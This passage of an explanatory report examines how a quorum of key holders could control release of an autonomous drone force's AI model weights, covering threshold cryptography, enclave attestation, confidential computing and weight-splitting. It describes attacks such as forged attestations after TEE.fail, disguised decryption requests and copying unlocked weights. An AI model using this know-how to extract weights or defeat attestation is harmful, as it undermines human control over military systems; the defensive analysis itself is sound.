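A university election at UCLouvain in Belgium did better. The trustees worked on laptops without hard disks or network connections while outside experts supervised, and the organisers destroyed the software discs afterwards. The program was short enough to review at the meeting, but the scheme needed every trustee's key to decrypt the votes. A k-of-n scheme takes much more code, and Benaloh and colleagues doubt that even an expert would be comfortable reviewing it during the ceremony.

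The drone force's holders should therefore have their own experts review the code in advance, and bring devices they bought themselves. They also need to know that messages really come from one another, since anyone relaying them could substitute keys of their own. At the end, all seven can meet face to face to compare a hash of the whole public record. They also have to check that the drone force actually uses the public key they made.

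### The encrypting machine is a hidden dealer

Even if the seven holders do all this perfectly, a machine at the data centre still needs the data key to encrypt the drones' model after training. For a few minutes, that machine has both the key and the readable weights.

The machine's operator can keep either one. The data key is only 64 hexadecimal characters, so it would fit on a sticky note. The operator could also encrypt a second copy of the data key to a different public key, or rig the machine to calculate the data key from a number the operator already knows. In that last case, there would be no stolen copy to find. The key holders could later unlock the drones as planned and see no sign that somebody else can too.

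If each key holder has a 10% chance of being corruptible, as assumed earlier, the chance that enough holders are corruptible for a wrongful release is about 0.018%. If the machine's operator also has a 10% chance of being corruptible, and can copy the key alone, the operator is more than 500 times as likely a source of failure as the quorum. Raising the quorum to six or seven would not reduce the risk from the operator.

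If the holders could encrypt the weights jointly, no machine would ever need to have the data key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites designs that split the key of AES, the standard cipher, among several parties. AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and the drones' model has 875 million of them. The call gives 256 as an example of "many" operations for a speed test. Even if joint encryption became fast enough, the training machines would already have had the readable weights.

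### Attestation, witnesses and timing

The operator has less opportunity to cheat if the weights are encrypted in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents from the machine's owner. The enclave's program creates the data key, encrypts the weights, outputs only the encrypted file and the encrypted data key, and erases the rest. The hardware then signs an attestation identifying the program it ran. For the drone force, the attestation should also include the quorum's public key and a hash of the encrypted file, so that holders can check that the program encrypted the right file to the right key. To prevent a rigged data key, the program can mix in a secret random number from each holder. The result is then unpredictable as long as at least one honest holder's number stays secret.

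Benaloh and colleagues point to a long history of attacks that extract secrets from enclaves through side channels, such as timing or power use. They describe hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that banks and others use for valuable keys, as physically stronger but expensive and complicated to run. Ordinary security chips in PCs can attest to the software but do not hide the data from the machine's owner. No attestation can show what happened to the weights before they reached the enclave.

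Benaloh and colleagues go further and suggest replacing human election trustees with a group of enclaves, which decrypt whatever the administrator asks them to and keep a log for auditors. That may suit elections, where the risk of later exposure deters abuse. Enclaves would be a poor replacement for the drone force's key holders, because a log that reveals an unlawful mission is of little use after a coup has succeeded.

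Witnesses can also reduce the risk that the operator copies the key. If the operator needs the help of three independent witnesses to do so, and each has the same 10% chance of being corruptible as the operator, the risk falls to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, slightly below that of the quorum itself. This assumes that an honest witness would notice the theft, which is doubtful. Benaloh and colleagues describe trustees who simply press the buttons they are told to press. A judge watching a technician type is unlikely to notice a 64-character leak, so at least some witnesses should be engineers who have read the program and checked that the machine is running it.

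The holders should also create their key before training begins. If they wait until the model is finished, an unencrypted 14-gigabyte file may sit on a disk for weeks while seven institutions agree on a date for the key ceremony, and routine backups may copy it elsewhere. If the public key exists from the start, the training system can encrypt every saved version of the weights straight away. A failed ceremony also does much less harm before training, because the holders can start again. The drawback is that the shares have to survive months of training before the first mission. If too many holders lose theirs in that time, the only saved copies of the model will be unreadable. The force can reduce this risk by replacing or refreshing shares during training.

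### NIST's Threshold Call

A government that wants to buy such a system can't yet cite a US standard for making the key. In January 2026 NIST published its Threshold Call, which invites teams to submit threshold schemes and related tools. Brandão describes it as a way to collect reference material and "not a competition for selection of a standard". NIST expects to report on the submissions in about 2027.

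The call covers distributed key generation, the general name for procedures like Pedersen's. Brandão and Peralta require the generated key to work like a normal one in later operations. A supplier should then be able to encrypt the drones' data key with ordinary software, without knowing that seven institutions each hold a share of the private key. Teams must also supply open-source code, performance tests, a list of known patents and a proof of security against participants who actively cheat.

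Before submitting a full package, each team has to present a preview. There have been three rounds, which NIST (2026) lists with the teams and their proposals:

| Round | Talks in 2026 | Write-ups | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26–29 January | 26 | 23 |
| 2 | 7–8 July | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 September – 13 October | 24 | 21 |

Of the 60 write-ups, 17 include key generation. One of them, TORTL, covers only key generation, for both elliptic curves, which most current systems use, and module lattices, the mathematics behind some of NIST's newer standards. Only three write-ups combine key generation with public-key encryption, which the drones' decryption gate needs. Most of the others pair it with signatures, which would suit a gate on the drones' firmware.

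A large quantum computer could reverse the exponentiation that Feldman's commitments rely on. NIST plans to disallow its existing quantum-vulnerable standards for signatures and public-key encryption by 2035, though they may still be used in hybrids that add a quantum-resistant layer. Shamir's sharing is safe by itself, but Brandão and Peralta warn that a careless commitment can expose an otherwise safe key. For example, a 256-bit AES key should withstand a quantum computer unless the holders publish elliptic-curve commitments to it. An enemy who copies a drone's encrypted files today could also store them until such a computer exists. That may not matter for a model that will be obsolete in five years, but the quorum's key might protect later models for decades.

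The PQarrots team proposes key generation and threshold encryption that should both resist quantum computers. Amber, Adamas and THQC offer quantum-resistant threshold decryption but don't list key generation, so a force using one of them would have to find a compatible method elsewhere or go back to a trusted dealer. For signatures, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS all generate shared keys for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard that NIST has published.

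These designs are still changing. *TCPT2* (2026), NIST's page for the second round, notes that the TALUS team revised its slides in September because an attack could recover the private key in an earlier version. A military buyer should probably wait for outside experts to examine the full packages, or use an older scheme such as Pedersen's with the extra proofs and add a quantum-resistant layer.

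The timetable has slipped more than once. Regenscheid (2025) announced in *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups* that a lapse in US government funding had postponed the first round. NIST originally wanted complete packages by 19 October 2026, which turned out to be six days after the last preview talks. It now says it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round, so the report planned for 2027 may also be late.

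## Releasing the key for one approved use

Once the seven holders have their shares and the drones have the encrypted weights, any five holders can unlock the model. Their approval must unlock it on 40 drones for six hours, but not for later missions. Threshold decryption solves part of this problem, and the rest depends on the drones' hardware and on whether the holders know what they are approving.

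### Assembling the key or keeping it apart

If five holders send their shares to one machine, it can rebuild the quorum's private key and decrypt the data key. The machine's owner could then keep the private key and unlock models whose use the holders have refused.

With threshold decryption, the holders keep their shares and send only partial results. *Secret sharing*, a set of course notes from UPF Cryptography, describes the method for ElGamal encryption. In the five-holder example from the key ceremony, any three holders can act together, the arithmetic is modulo 311, and the public key is 7⁹ = 113. The private key, s, is 9, but nobody has calculated it.

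1. The data centre picks a random number r, say 5, and computes c = g^r = 7⁵ = 13. It also raises the public key to the power r, which gives 113⁵ = 225, and multiplies the data key by the result. If the data key is 20, the product is 20 × 225 = 146. The encrypted data key is the pair 13 and 146.
2. Each holder raises c to the power of their own share, s_i, and sends the partial result c^(s_i). The first three holders have the shares 24, 13 and 7, so they send 13²⁴ = 168, 13¹³ = 32 and 13⁷ = 224.
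3. The drone raises each partial result to that holder's multiplier from Lagrange interpolation and multiplies the results together. The multipliers are again 3, −3 and 1, so the product is 168³ × 32⁻³ × 224 = 225.
4. The drone divides 146 by 225, modulo 311, and gets the data key, 20.

The third step works because multiplying powers of c adds their exponents. The weighted shares add up to the private key, 9, as before, so the product is c^s, which here is 13⁹. The drone obtains this product but not the key, and with numbers of realistic size it could not work backwards to the key.

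The version in the course notes hides the message in an exponent, which the receiver has to find by search. Searching is practical only for small numbers, and a 256-bit data key is far too large. Real systems usually derive an ordinary encryption key from c^s and use it to encrypt the data key. Docs.rs' *newton-core 0.4.16*, a published code library, similarly combines the partial results and passes the outcome to a standard encryption routine.

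### Wrong answers and disguised requests

A single wrong partial result spoils the product, and the drone can't identify which holder sent it. Das, Ren and Yang describe the usual remedy in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*. Each holder has their own public key, g^(s_i), and holder 1's is 7²⁴ = 83. Holder 1 can then attach a short proof that the same secret number turns 7 into 83 and 13 into 168. The drone discards any partial result that fails this check, so a saboteur among the first five holders can delay a mission only until a sixth holder answers.

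Plain ElGamal also lets a dishonest requester disguise which data key the holders are decrypting. Suppose the holders will approve a reconnaissance model but not an attack model. The commander takes the 13 from the attack model's encrypted data key, multiplies it by 7 and submits the result, 91, as part of the reconnaissance request, so the holders never see the 13. Their partial results combine to 91⁹ = 234. If the commander can read these results and divides 234 by the public key, 113, the answer is 225, which unlocks the attack model.

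The Shoup–Gennaro scheme, a variant of ElGamal, prevents this. The data centre attaches a proof that only someone who knows r can produce, and every holder checks it before answering. The commander doesn't know r, so he or she can't produce a valid proof for the 91. But the commander could still submit the attack model's genuine encrypted key under the wrong name, so the holders also need their own list of which encrypted key belongs to which model.

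The security proofs for the older decryption schemes, like the one for the key ceremony, don't cover an attacker who watches the holders before choosing whom to corrupt. Das and colleagues modify both schemes to withstand such an attacker. They add factors based on shares of zero to each partial result, and these cancel out when the drone combines the results. A buyer should ask suppliers about protection against this kind of attacker, because Brandão and Peralta require a proof of security against participants who cheat but only a technical argument for this case.

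### Why the quorum decrypts only a small key

The holders use threshold decryption on the data key, which is a single 32-byte piece, so even a slow offline device can process it almost at once. They could in principle use it on the weights themselves, but 14 gigabytes makes about 440 million such pieces, and each of the five holders would have to process all of them. Each would also have to send every drone a set of partial results as large as the model, which for 40 drones adds up to 2,800 gigabytes across the five holders.

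The drone's chip then decrypts the weights with an ordinary cipher, which needs the whole data key. So although threshold decryption keeps the quorum's private key in pieces, every drone that flies holds the complete data key.

A drone wouldn't need the data key if it could run the model in encrypted form. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (Aloufi and Hu, 2019) describes a version of this for decision trees. Several owners encrypt their models, a cloud server computes on them without decrypting them, and the owners help decrypt only the final answer. In the drone force, the holders would have to help decrypt 20 answers a second for each drone throughout the flight. That would give them excellent control, but computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a drone even without the joint decryption.

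### From request to erasure

A release begins with the order, which specifies the drones, the area, the hours and the model version. It should also include the hash of the software the drones will run and an expiry time for the request.

Each holder replies with a nonce, a random number they have never used before. Without one, the commander's staff could record a drone's attestation while it was running approved software, install other software and send the holders the recording. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common way to show that an attestation is fresh. In the IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), a later draft for devices applying for security certificates, the authority issues a nonce with an expiry time, and the device must include it in its evidence. The drones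 should include a nonce from every holder who takes part, because a single corrupt supplier could hand out an old nonce.

The drone's enclave then creates a temporary public-private key pair. The chip signs an attestation containing its identity, the hash of its software, the nonces, the hash of the order and the temporary public key. The holders rely on the chip's attestation, so a forged one would deceive them.

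Each holder's device checks the attestation and displays the order. If the holder approves, the device computes the partial result, attaches its proof and encrypts both with the drone's temporary public key. For five holders and 40 drones, that is 200 short messages. The commander's own network can carry them, because only the intended drone's enclave can read each one.

This also prevents the staff from reusing an old approval. A holder's partial result for a particular encrypted data key is the same every time, so anyone who saved five readable results could recover that data key later. Here the staff can save only encrypted copies. When the mission ends, the enclave erases the temporary private key along with the data key and the weights, so nobody can decrypt the saved copies.

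The data key is only a number and can't expire, so the enclave's program has to enforce the time limit, using a clock that the commander can't turn back. A counter in the chip that only runs forwards is safer than a satellite time signal, which someone could fake. The holders can't watch the erasure. They can only use the attestation to check that the drone was running a program that is supposed to erase its keys.

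Changing a drone's battery could also end a mission early, because the enclave's memory loses the key when the power goes off. The force would need a backup supply to power the memory during battery changes, or the holders would have to approve the key's release again after each one.

### A working comparison: EigenAI

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for checking disputed AI answers without publishing private data. One intended use is settling bets in prediction markets. The model's operator encrypts each request and answer to a public key and publishes the encrypted record. If someone formally disputes an answer, each member of a committee of verifiers reruns the request in an enclave.

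Several servers hold shares of the private key. Each server checks that the verifier's enclave is genuine, is running the approved program and has a fresh attestation. The server sends its share over an encrypted connection only after these checks pass. The enclave rebuilds the private key in memory, decrypts the record, runs the model again and erases the key.

The new answer has to match the old one exactly. In 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 chips, all the answers matched, but answers from an H100 never matched those from an older A100. After a mission, the drone force's holders could use the same technique by feeding the recorded camera frames into the approved model on the same type of chip and checking whether it produced the recorded steering commands.

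The drone force should not copy EigenAI's way of releasing the key. Every verifier on the committee rebuilds the whole private key, so a leak from one enclave could expose every record encrypted to that key. Alves and colleagues limit the damage by changing the key periodically and having the servers refuse requests for old keys, but someone who has already copied an old key can still decrypt the records it protects. The servers also release their shares automatically to any enclave that passes the checks, whereas the drone force's holders have to judge an order. EigenAI deters dishonest operators by taking their financial deposits, which would do little to deter someone about to seize a country.

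### One data key for the fleet or one per drone

The data centre could encrypt the weights once and put the same file on all 1,000 drones, or it could encrypt them separately for each drone, with a different data key each time. Separate encryption would produce 14 terabytes of encrypted files for every new version of the model, and each holder would have to compute 40 partial results for a 40-drone mission instead of one, but neither requirement is a serious obstacle.

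| What a thief gets from one captured drone | One data key for the fleet | One data key per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the encrypted file | Nothing readable | Nothing readable |
| The data key | Opens the file on all 1,000 drones | Opens the file on that drone |
| The readable weights | A model that runs on any suitable chip | A model that runs on any suitable chip |

Separate keys help less than the middle row suggests, because every drone carries the same weights. A thief with one drone's data key and a copy of its encrypted file can decrypt them. Separate keys protect the rest of the fleet only if signed firmware makes the other drones reject any weights not encrypted under their own keys.

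If the drones do refuse them, separate keys expose far fewer drones. Suppose again that each drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its data key during a mission. With 40 drones flying, the chance of at least one leak is about 3.9%. If all 1,000 drones share a key, one leak exposes them all, so a mission would expose about 39 drones on average. With separate keys, the average would be 0.04.

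The force should also send the partial results directly to the drones. A ground server that collected them and handed out the data keys would be simpler to run, but anyone who captured it during a release could get all 40 keys.

### What the key cannot control

Once the model is running, the key has no further effect. The same weights can steer a drone over the border district or the capital, and toward smugglers or protesters, so other parts of the system have to enforce the limits in the order.

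The firmware can check the drone's position and the time against the order and block flight or firing outside the permitted area and hours. This works only if the commander can't replace the firmware or feed it a false position. Physical limits, such as removing the drone's missiles or fitting a battery too small to reach a distant city, are cruder but harder to evade. If the holders approve an unarmed flight, they could send an inspector to check that the drones leave without weapons.

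Purpose is much harder to enforce, because armed infiltrators and a crowd of civilians may look alike from the air. Requiring permission more often would not necessarily help. Cheng and colleagues propose models that need separate permission for every input, which the user gets by sending the owner a hash of that input. Key holders who received 20 hashes a second from each drone would be approving pictures they couldn't see, so someone with authority to stop an attack would still have to watch what the drones were doing.

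### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit had kept the money in a wallet that needed at least three authorised signatures for any transfer. The signers approved the transaction themselves, so the thieves didn't have to steal their keys.

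The signers used a web application made by another company, Safe. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts how attackers tricked a Safe developer, took over the developer's computer and stole temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account. They then altered the application. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that investigators dated the altered code to 19 February, two days before the theft.

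Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the code did. The application worked normally until one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer from this wallet. The code sent a different transaction to the signer's own wallet for signature, then restored the original details so that the next signer would also see a routine transfer. The transaction they actually signed replaced the program controlling Bybit's wallet with one belonging to the attackers.

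The signers' wallets could have revealed the switch, but only in technical data, most of it long strings of letters and digits. One sign was a field called "operation", which had changed from 0 to 1. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have approved it. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the application and did not check the message carefully.

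Requiring more signatures would probably not have prevented the Bybit theft, because one altered application could mislead any number of honest signers. The drone force's estimated 0.018% risk of wrongful release accounts only for corruptible key holders and omits the risk that honest ones are deceived.

### What the holders need to see

Each key holder should read the order on a device that the commander's staff neither supply nor update. The same device should also compute the partial result. If a laptop displays the order and a separate device holds the key share, an attacker who controls the laptop can show the holder one order and send the device another.

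The order also has to be readable. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet, limited to the two kinds of transfer it needed, so that people could understand the requests. A device for releasing drone keys should likewise accept only one kind of request, with a few fixed fields. It should show the area on a map, because few judges would notice if two altered digits moved the coordinates from the border to the capital. Rivas and colleagues also suggest automatically checking requests against fixed policies. For the drones, such a check could reject any armed flight over a city unless the holders had agreed to a special procedure.

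Holders also need time to refuse, as a theft from the cryptocurrency platform Drift showed on 1 April 2026. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could authorise administrative changes. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, reports that the attackers duped the council into approving transactions weeks before they took effect. Approvals on Solana, the blockchain that Drift uses, normally lapse within minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce can keep them valid indefinitely. (A nonce in an attestation has the opposite purpose, which is to make old messages useless.)

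BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), written by a company that sells security audits, reports that the signatures the attacker had collected became invalid when Drift changed a council member on 27 March, but that by 30 March the attacker appeared to have enough new ones. Drift had no waiting period for administrative changes, so the attacker gained control immediately after using the approvals and withdrew some $285 million in about 12 minutes. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that signers can withdraw, and a delay before important changes take effect.

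In the drone force, the delay has to come before the holders send their partial results, because nobody can take back a data key once a drone has recovered it. Each holder's device could wait, for example, until two hours after all seven holders had received the order. Otherwise, five quick holders could unlock the drones on a fraudulent order before the other two had read it, and one of those two might have spotted the fraud. Five holders could tamper with their devices to skip the wait, but five dishonest holders can unlock the drones anyway. The main drawback is that two hours may be too long for an urgent mission.

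An accurate display doesn't help if the order contains false information. If the staff describe a protest as an armed incursion, all seven devices will show that description. The holders need to be able to ask somebody outside the commander's staff what is happening in the district, and the waiting period has to be long enough for them to get an answer.

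## Stopping the weights from being copied after they are unlocked

A commander who copies the decrypted weights from one drone during a mission never needs the key holders again, and the copy fits on a cheap memory card. Nobody can relock that copy, whereas crews can relock some permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, after a cancelled order and leave the bomb as secure as it was before.

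### One device is enough

Aarne and Petrie sort attacks on rule-enforcing AI chips by how many devices the attacker has to compromise. Secretly training a forbidden model requires compromising many chips. Breaking a rule about how people use or fine-tune a model can require only a few. Extracting a powerful model "may only require compromising one device".

This makes spot checks much less useful. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If the sampling rate is p and n devices are rigged, the chance of testing at least one rigged device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 63% if 1,000 devices are rigged, but only 0.1% if one is. To have an even chance of finding a single rigged drone in the force of 1,000, inspectors would have to test 500.

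The weights can also be copied during a lawful mission. A commander who plans to misuse the drones next year can request a border patrol now, get five honest approvals, and copy the model while it is running.

### Where the weights are readable

An AI server has an ordinary processor and one or more accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. The weights start on a disk, pass through the processor's memory, and cross a link to the accelerator's memory, where they stay. The arithmetic units read them from there for every input. In an ordinary server, encryption protects only the copy on the disk.

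Confidential computing extends the idea of an enclave to most of this route. NVIDIA introduced it for accelerators with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and improved it in the next, Blackwell. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's version works only alongside a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. TDX and SEV isolate a virtual machine and encrypt its memory so that the server's administrator can't read it.

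| Place | Ordinary server | Server with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted with the data key | Encrypted with the data key |
| Processor memory | Readable | Encrypted |
| Link from processor to accelerator | Readable | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Readable | Encrypted on Blackwell, readable on Hopper |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Readable, but with restricted access |
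| Arithmetic units | Readable | Readable, but with restricted access |

The quorum would act at the start of this process. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the model's owner releases secrets such as decryption keys only after a remote service has checked signed evidence from the accelerator and the processor against a list of known-good software. In the drone force's data centre, the holders would send their partial results after the server passes this check. Attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, so a server that passes in the morning may still be running the model in the evening without another check.

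### The dispute about accelerator memory

Recent papers disagree about whether confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in the accelerator's memory (fifth row of the table). *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that it controls who may read that memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that the weights stay encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory.

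Jain and colleagues are almost certainly right. Asad and Grunseid list the link to the processor, the command channel and the links between accelerators as encrypted by the hardware, but not the memory. They also say that they measured only speed and took the security guarantee as given. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which examines an H100 in detail, states that code and data have to be unencrypted in the accelerator's memory for the chip to process them. NVIDIA's own paper may have added to the confusion, because it mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories" but describes the accelerator decrypting everything on arrival.

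Speed is the usual reason for leaving this memory unencrypted. To process 20 camera frames a second, a drone's chip has to read its 14 gigabytes of weights about once per frame, or about 280 gigabytes a second. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, one processor core could encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes a second, so keeping up would take about 20 cores. Dedicated circuits could do it faster, and processors already use them for their own memory, but Jain and colleagues consider the cost prohibitive for accelerators.

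How much this matters depends on who can reach the memory. On NVIDIA's server chips, the memory is in the same sealed package as the processor. Gu and colleagues treat probing inside that package as out of scope because it is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That is reassuring for a company that rents one server, but less so against a commander who has 1,000 drones and could ruin 30 chips to succeed with the 31st. The small computers a drone might carry also often have their memory in separate chips on the circuit board, where it is easier to reach.

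CloakLM is a program that scatters and shuffles the weights in accelerator memory, so that someone who captures the raw contents can't easily reassemble the model. Jain and colleagues say the aim is to make the theft harder, not to keep the weights secret. They also assume that the attacker doesn't control the operating system, because its records show where every piece went. The commander's staff run the operating system, so CloakLM would not stop them.

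### What the protection costs

Confidential computing used to have a reputation for being slow, and Jain and colleagues reported an added delay of 10–20%. Asad and Grunseid found a much smaller delay when they ran the same models on the same Blackwell server with the protection on and off.

| Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four accelerators, long answers | About 1.5% |
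| Eight accelerators, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight accelerators, short answers | About 14% |
| One accelerator, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% (24% in one low-precision format) |

The delay comes from the encrypted links, while the arithmetic hardly slows down. To run a model, the processor sends the accelerator a stream of small jobs, and encrypting the command channel adds about 12 microseconds to each. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sent 181 jobs for each step of a simulated language model. Sent separately, the jobs took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. Bundling them into one submission cut the slowdown to 4%.

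NVIDIA reports performance losses of 1% to 7.5% for a large model on the newer Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both presumably want to report low losses. But the two sets of results are close, and Asad and Grunseid also publish their unfavourable ones. Confidential computing would add three or four days to a 30-day training run, so the slowdown is no longer a good excuse for the drone force's data centre to go without it.

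The accelerator in some of these tests drew between 545 and 728 watts, far too much for a small drone, and it also needs a server processor from Intel or AMD. The drones would need a low-power chip with its own enclave. The measurements above don't show how fast or secure such a chip would be.

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is even further from something a drone could carry. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a rack in which 72 accelerators and 36 processors form a single protected domain. This would let the force train or run a much larger model within that protection. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts "every bus", meaning the connections that carry data between chips. Encrypting those connections doesn't settle whether the weights are still unencrypted once they reach the accelerator's memory, and a buyer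 should get a written answer on this.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could defeat much of this protection. The attack, also called TEE.fail, is named after "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave. Earlier work had put the price of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000. The researchers did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same.

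Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that the official checks rated fully trusted and up to date. Anyone who has one of these keys can sign false statements about what software a machine is running. They also ran AI software with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, partly by presenting another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. On an AMD server, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

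Intel and AMD did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several generations of Xeon server processors and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that both companies gave the same answer earlier, when other researchers published similar attacks on older memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix its current processors.

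NVIDIA's position is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail appeared, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks", including attacks on the server's ordinary memory, among NVIDIA's goals. But NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and both exclude such attacks from the protection they offer. A buyer who read only NVIDIA's paper could expect protection that none of the three companies provides.

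Chuang and colleagues report that, without a repair, some users now check that a server is in a secure data centre, while others accept only particular processors that they know are held by someone trustworthy.

### When the commander owns the machines

The vendors' exclusion is reasonable for their usual customers. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company worries about hackers and nosy administrators, and the company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. But in a quorum-gated force, the safeguards are meant to restrain the commander, who controls the building and has workshops, engineers, spare machines and months to work.

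With a stolen attestation key, the staff could get around the release procedure even if every holder were honest. They would wait for a lawful mission and send the holders a genuine order, but with a forged attestation in place of the drone's. The forgery would contain a temporary public key made on a laptop. Five holders would check it, find nothing wrong and encrypt their partial results to the laptop. The staff would then have the data key, and the holders' records would show a routine patrol.

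The commander also has more time to extract the signing key than the data key. The data key reaches a drone only when a mission begins, but a chip that can attest to its software needs a signing key from the start, so that key is in the drone while it sits in the hangar. After TEE.fail, a supplier has to show that its chip withstands attacks by a skilled owner, and calling the chip a "secure enclave" isn't enough. TEE.fail concerned server processors, though, and doesn't prove that anyone can extract the key from a drone's chip.

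Software flaws are a second way in. Gu and colleagues list many weaknesses that researchers have found in Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines, and point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has also defeated the accelerator's protection. They found NVIDIA's part hard to judge because much of it is secret, and they had to work out what its security processors do from patents, partly open software and intercepted messages. Experts working for the key holders would have the same trouble.

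The holders also have to trust the manufacturer. NVIDIA's accelerators run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and each accelerator proves its identity with a key that NVIDIA installed at the factory. If the government could force the manufacturer to sign special firmware, it might not need the seven holders.

In the data centre, the force can deal with most of this by putting the building outside the commander's control. The holders could own the servers, keep them at a guarded site that no single institution controls, and release the data key only to those servers' processors. The commander's staff would send in data and receive answers without physical access to the machines. Checking a server's location is not enough, because a military base may be secure but still under the commander's control.

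This doesn't work for the drones, because the commander needs to have them to use them. A casing that erases the keys when someone opens it would help, as would a chip that encrypts all of its external memory. Giving each drone its own data key and attestation key would also let the holders reject a drone they suspect. These measures make copying harder, but copying the weights from just one of 1,000 drones is enough to defeat them.

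### Splitting the model between institutions

The alternative is to never have the whole readable model in one place. The simplest version divides it by layers, the stages through which a model passes its data. A model of seven billion weights typically has about 32 layers, so four institutions could run eight each. The first would process a camera frame and pass its results to the second, and so on down the chain. If each handover took 10 milliseconds, the handovers would delay each frame by about 40 milliseconds. The chain could still handle 20 frames a second, because the institutions would work on different frames at the same time.

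The drawback is that all four have to take part, so any one can ground the force. A 5-of-7 rule is possible with divided weights but unsatisfactory. The engineers would cut the model into 35 pieces, one for each possible group of four holders, and give each piece only to the three holders outside that group. Any five holders then have all 35 pieces between them, and any four are missing exactly one. Each holder stores 15 pieces, or 6 gigabytes.

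But four holders have 34 of the 35 pieces, or 97% of the weights. That is probably close to a working model, whereas four shares of a cryptographic key are useless without a fifth. In the LoREnc experiments, fine-tuning repaired much of the damage to a model that had lost its most important patterns, and the piece missing here would be less carefully chosen than those patterns were.

Like LoREnc, SLIP, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, separates a small, important part of the weights from the rest, but it keeps that part on a trusted machine and never sends it to the device. The trusted machine takes part in every calculation, while a faster, untrusted machine does most of the computation. The trusted machine adds random numbers to the values it sends out and removes their effect from the replies, so the untrusted machine can't use the exchange to work out the missing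 part. The final answers are the same as the original model's.

This could suit a quorum gate in a data centre well. The commander could own the expensive accelerators, and the holders would need only a modest machine of their own in the next room and could switch it off. The same worry about fine-tuning applies, since the commander would have most of the weights and could try to retrain the rest.

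The exchanges are a serious problem on a drone. If each of 32 layers needs four exchanges by radio and each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, an answer takes 2.6 seconds, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second would move almost 40 metres in that time. An enemy could also stop the model by jamming the radio. Engineers could put the trusted part in a small protected chip on board, but then the commander would have both parts again.

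### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation gives a much stronger guarantee against copying. Engineers split every weight into random-looking shares, as in a secret-sharing scheme, and the parties run the model without reassembling the weights.

Suppose two holders share a weight of 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 13. Each holder's share is 9, and the two shares add up to 18, which is 5 modulo 13. To multiply the weight by a camera value of 3 without knowing the weight, each holder multiplies 9 by 3 and gets 27, which is 1 modulo 13. The two results add up to 2, which is the correct answer because 5 × 3 = 15, which is also 2 modulo 13.

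This step takes little work because both holders know the camera value. But they have to keep the results in shares too, because anyone who recorded enough inputs and results for one layer could solve for its weights using simultaneous equations. Multiplying a shared weight by a shared value requires messages between the holders, because it combines one holder's share of the weight with the other's share of the value. Simple decisions, such as keeping a number only if it is positive, need many more messages.

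A language model contains billions of such steps. PUMA, a system from 2023, ran a model with seven billion weights, the same size as the drones', across three servers and took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word). SIGMA, from the same year, used accelerators and ran a model with 13 billion weights in 44 seconds, during which the drone would fly 660 metres. The drones' model has 50 milliseconds for each camera frame, so these systems are roughly 900 to 6,000 times too slow, well above the 100-fold slowdown that Reuel and colleagues give for this family of methods.

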